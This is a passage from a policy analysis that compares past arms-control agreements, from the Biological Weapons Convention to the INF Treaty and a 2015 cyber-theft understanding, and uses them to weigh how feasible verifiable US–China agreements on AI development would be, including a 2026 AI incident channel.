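Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. This was the trade-off between transparency and security described earlier. The convention remains in force, with more than 180 members.

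### The parallel nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Treaty talks could have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

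Neither leader made his first steps strictly conditional on the other's. The link was an expectation that each would match the other, and a government that felt cheated could stop. Both also had reasons to act alone. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact had removed much of the weapons' military purpose, and an attempted coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet ones.

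The United States completed its withdrawal by July 1992 and eliminated about 2,000 ground-launched warheads. By then Russia had brought tactical warheads home from the other former Soviet republics, but nobody verified how many it destroyed. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 15,000 to nearly 22,000, so even an exact count of the remaining warheads would not have shown how many Russia had destroyed. US officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises, and Russia replied that they were not legally binding.

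The withdrawals are probably the best example of two rivals restraining themselves quickly without inspections. They look like a mild form of the assurance game from the first section, because each side preferred to restrain itself if the other did and lost little if the other fell short. By contrast, a frontier developer asked to stop training would give up its most valuable activity.

### The INF Treaty, 1987–2019

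The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Reagan had proposed eliminating such missiles in 1981, and the two sides reached a treaty six years later. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union took on the same duties, and either could leave with six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. For 13 years, each side inspected the other's missile bases and monitored the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Banning the missiles completely made inspection easier, because finding even one was enough to establish a breach and inspectors did not have to check a count against a limit.

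Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled, on the assumption that the missiles were gone. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to US intelligence, Russia first tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could look permissible, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far and accused the United States of violating the treaty.

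The United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty for five years without bringing it back into compliance, and left the treaty in August 2019. It also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. Inspections had worked well for the weapons that existed in 1987, but they had stopped before the disputed Russian missile appeared. An AI agreement would probably need inspections that last as long as its limits.

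### The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to benefit its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and was preparing sanctions shortly before the meeting. The two promises were parallel, and the main deterrent against a breach was the threat of US sanctions.

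Investigators can often find an intrusion in a victim's network, but they must then establish who was behind it, whether a government supported them and whether a company was supposed to benefit. In the best-known count, *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the US security company FireEye examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups it linked to China. Intrusions fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

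The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so the understanding cannot explain all of it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against corruption, and the exposure and prosecution of Chinese hackers. The hackers may have become fewer but more skilful. If the true number of intrusions halved and investigators became only a third as likely to notice each one, the count would fall from 60 to 10.

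Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported hacking attempts against US technology and pharmaceutical companies within days of the announcement. By late 2018, during a trade war between the two countries, US officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its promise, which China denied. The understanding may have produced two or three years of partial restraint, but the evidence doesn't show how much of that was due to the understanding and how much to the indictments and threatened sanctions.

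### Human control over nuclear weapons and other military decisions

Presidents Biden and Xi took their countries' first joint position on military AI when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Central Television's *世界周刊丨中美AI“拐点”？* (2026). US and Chinese officials had held their first talks on AI in Geneva that May.

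Neither side's duty depends on the other's conduct, and the statement does not provide for inspections. A satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program decides to launch. Even an officer who is present might approve whatever the software recommends. A defector or an intercepted document could expose a breach, but otherwise the evidence might come only after a launch. The promise may still be stable, because neither leader has much to gain from giving up control of his own nuclear weapons.

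Two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that the two countries had gone further. The day after Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese state news agency's account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military limits.

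The US and Chinese governments would also have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human involvement is enough. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on volny.centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

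States are probably more tempted to break this broader promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. A side that waits for human approval in a fast battle may lose it. The United States also plans an "AI-first" military. China Central Television cites a CNN report of a US operation that nearly went wrong after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked into the report's origins. Humans were making the decision but relying on a machine's mistake. Outsiders learned of it from a news report, and no inspection would have revealed it.

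### The incident channel and the dialogue

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the White House and Chinese statements side by side. The two statements agree on almost everything except the name of the technology, which one calls SI and the other AI.

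The channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a crisis. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, the first government could use it to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The statements do not define an incident or specify when a government must report one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer at each end.

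A working channel needs several steps, which the technology analyst Paul Triolo sets out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*:

1. Each government requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on a threshold for telling each other.
3. Technical staff on both sides run the channel and protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

Without the first step, a government may not know about an incident at one of its own companies, so others can infer little about its good faith from its silence.

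The published terms do not make either side's reporting conditional on the other's, though a government that received no reports would probably stop sending them. Each side could check the other's reports against incidents it discovered itself. If US investigators found ten Chinese incidents that met the threshold, and China had already reported six of them, the US could estimate that China reports about 60% of its incidents. This estimate would be too high if governments more readily admit the incidents that foreigners can discover.

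Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but there were no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

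*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next US–China AI dialogue. By early December neither government appeared to have published any results from it. Relations had also worsened. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that the United States had tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, which China called economic coercion, and had warned US companies about the growing risks of doing business in China. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

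Neither country has yet promised to limit its AI development if the other does. The channel and the dialogue could prepare for such a promise by giving officials practice in sharing information, but a country would learn little about the other's secret training runs from an honest report about a runaway agent.

### Whether deeper agreement is feasible

People who think a deeper agreement would be unsafe can point to the Soviet biological weapons programme. If China or the United States signed a pause but kept training in secret, the other might discover this only after falling behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI catalogue, assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on a secret project and potentially billions more on defeating the checks.

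The state of the AI race also makes agreement harder. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Restricting chip exports also gives the United States an alternative to an agreement, because it slows Chinese developers whatever China promises.

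One argument that verification can be built in time is that rivals have sometimes changed their minds quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and relatively quick cooperation. An AI disaster or a near miss might do the same. They add that states might still cooperate only if they could verify compliance, which is a reason to develop the checks before a crisis. More money and staff could speed up development considerably, and inspectors could start counting chips while the other checks are being developed.

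Governments can start with a limited agreement before they can verify everything. In the earlier example without false alarms, where one period's cooperation is worth 1, a government does at least as well by complying if the gain from a secret breach is no more than nine times the probability of detection. A check that catches 10% of breaches can therefore protect an agreement only if the gain from cheating is at most 0.9, while a check that catches 50% allows for a gain of up to 4.5. The two governments could begin with a modest limit and tighten it as their checks improved, much as the 1963 treaty left underground tests for later. This works only if the smaller agreement reduces the temptation to cheat by more than it reduces the benefits of cooperation.

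The two views differ most about how much time is available. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, and its inspectors looked for objects that both sides already knew how to count. Amodei thinks that slowing down could be very valuable even if it gained only a year or two before models reached critical capabilities. If governments have only that long, two of them starting from a notification channel would have to move much faster than the United States and the Soviet Union did. They could plausibly agree on limits for very large data centres in that time. A ban on algorithmic research would still be unsafe for a side that complied, because it couldn't tell whether the other side was complying too.

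### The cases compared

| Agreement | Link between duties | What each side could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Each stopped while the others did | Most explosions, but not preparations or tiny experiments | Held for 34 months, then the Soviet Union resumed after preparing |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None, apart from a right to leave | Almost nothing inside laboratories | Large secret Soviet programme, exposed by a defector |
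| Withdrawals of 1991 | Expected but not required | US withdrawals fairly well, Russian destruction poorly | Thousands of weapons withdrawn, final Russian numbers uncertain |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Equal duties and a right to leave | Missile bases and one factory on each side, until 2001 | All declared missiles destroyed, then a suspected Russian breach and US exit |
| Cyber theft, 2015 | Parallel promises under threat of sanctions | Some intrusions, but seldom who ordered them or why | Fewer detected intrusions for a time, causes disputed |
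| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | None | Almost nothing | No known breach, but none would be likely to show |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | None announced | Incidents that cross borders or become public | No published results by early December |

### Limits of the evidence

The United States took part in every one of these agreements, and the Soviet Union or Russia in most of them, so they are weak evidence of how other rivals would behave. They also coincided with larger political changes. Gorbachev's wish to end the Cold War helps explain both the INF inspections and the 1991 withdrawals, and it is hard to know how either would have gone under a different Soviet leader.

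Undetected violations are missing from the historical record, which can make these agreements look more successful than they were. Suppose states made ten such agreements, secretly broke four and were caught in two. Historians would count eight successes when there were really six. If the leak at Sverdlovsk and defecting scientists had not exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, the Biological Weapons Convention might look like proof that states can ban weapons without inspections.

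Governments tend to accept weak verification for weapons they already want to give up, as the United States did with biological weapons and short-range nuclear warheads. The record may therefore make uninspected promises look safer than they would be for something both sides value highly.

Software is easier to copy than most of the weapons in these cases. Inspectors who watch a missile being crushed know it is gone, but a developer that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy. A few months of secret AI training might also put one side in the lead, whereas the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban for 17 years without winning the Cold War. Private companies build most frontier models, so a government may be unable to keep its promise until it can control what those companies do.

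Large AI training runs are easier to check than germ laboratories, which can be small and look like ordinary medical facilities. A large training run is more like a missile base, because it uses traceable chips and conspicuous buildings. Research on better algorithms, however, can be hidden much as a germ laboratory can.
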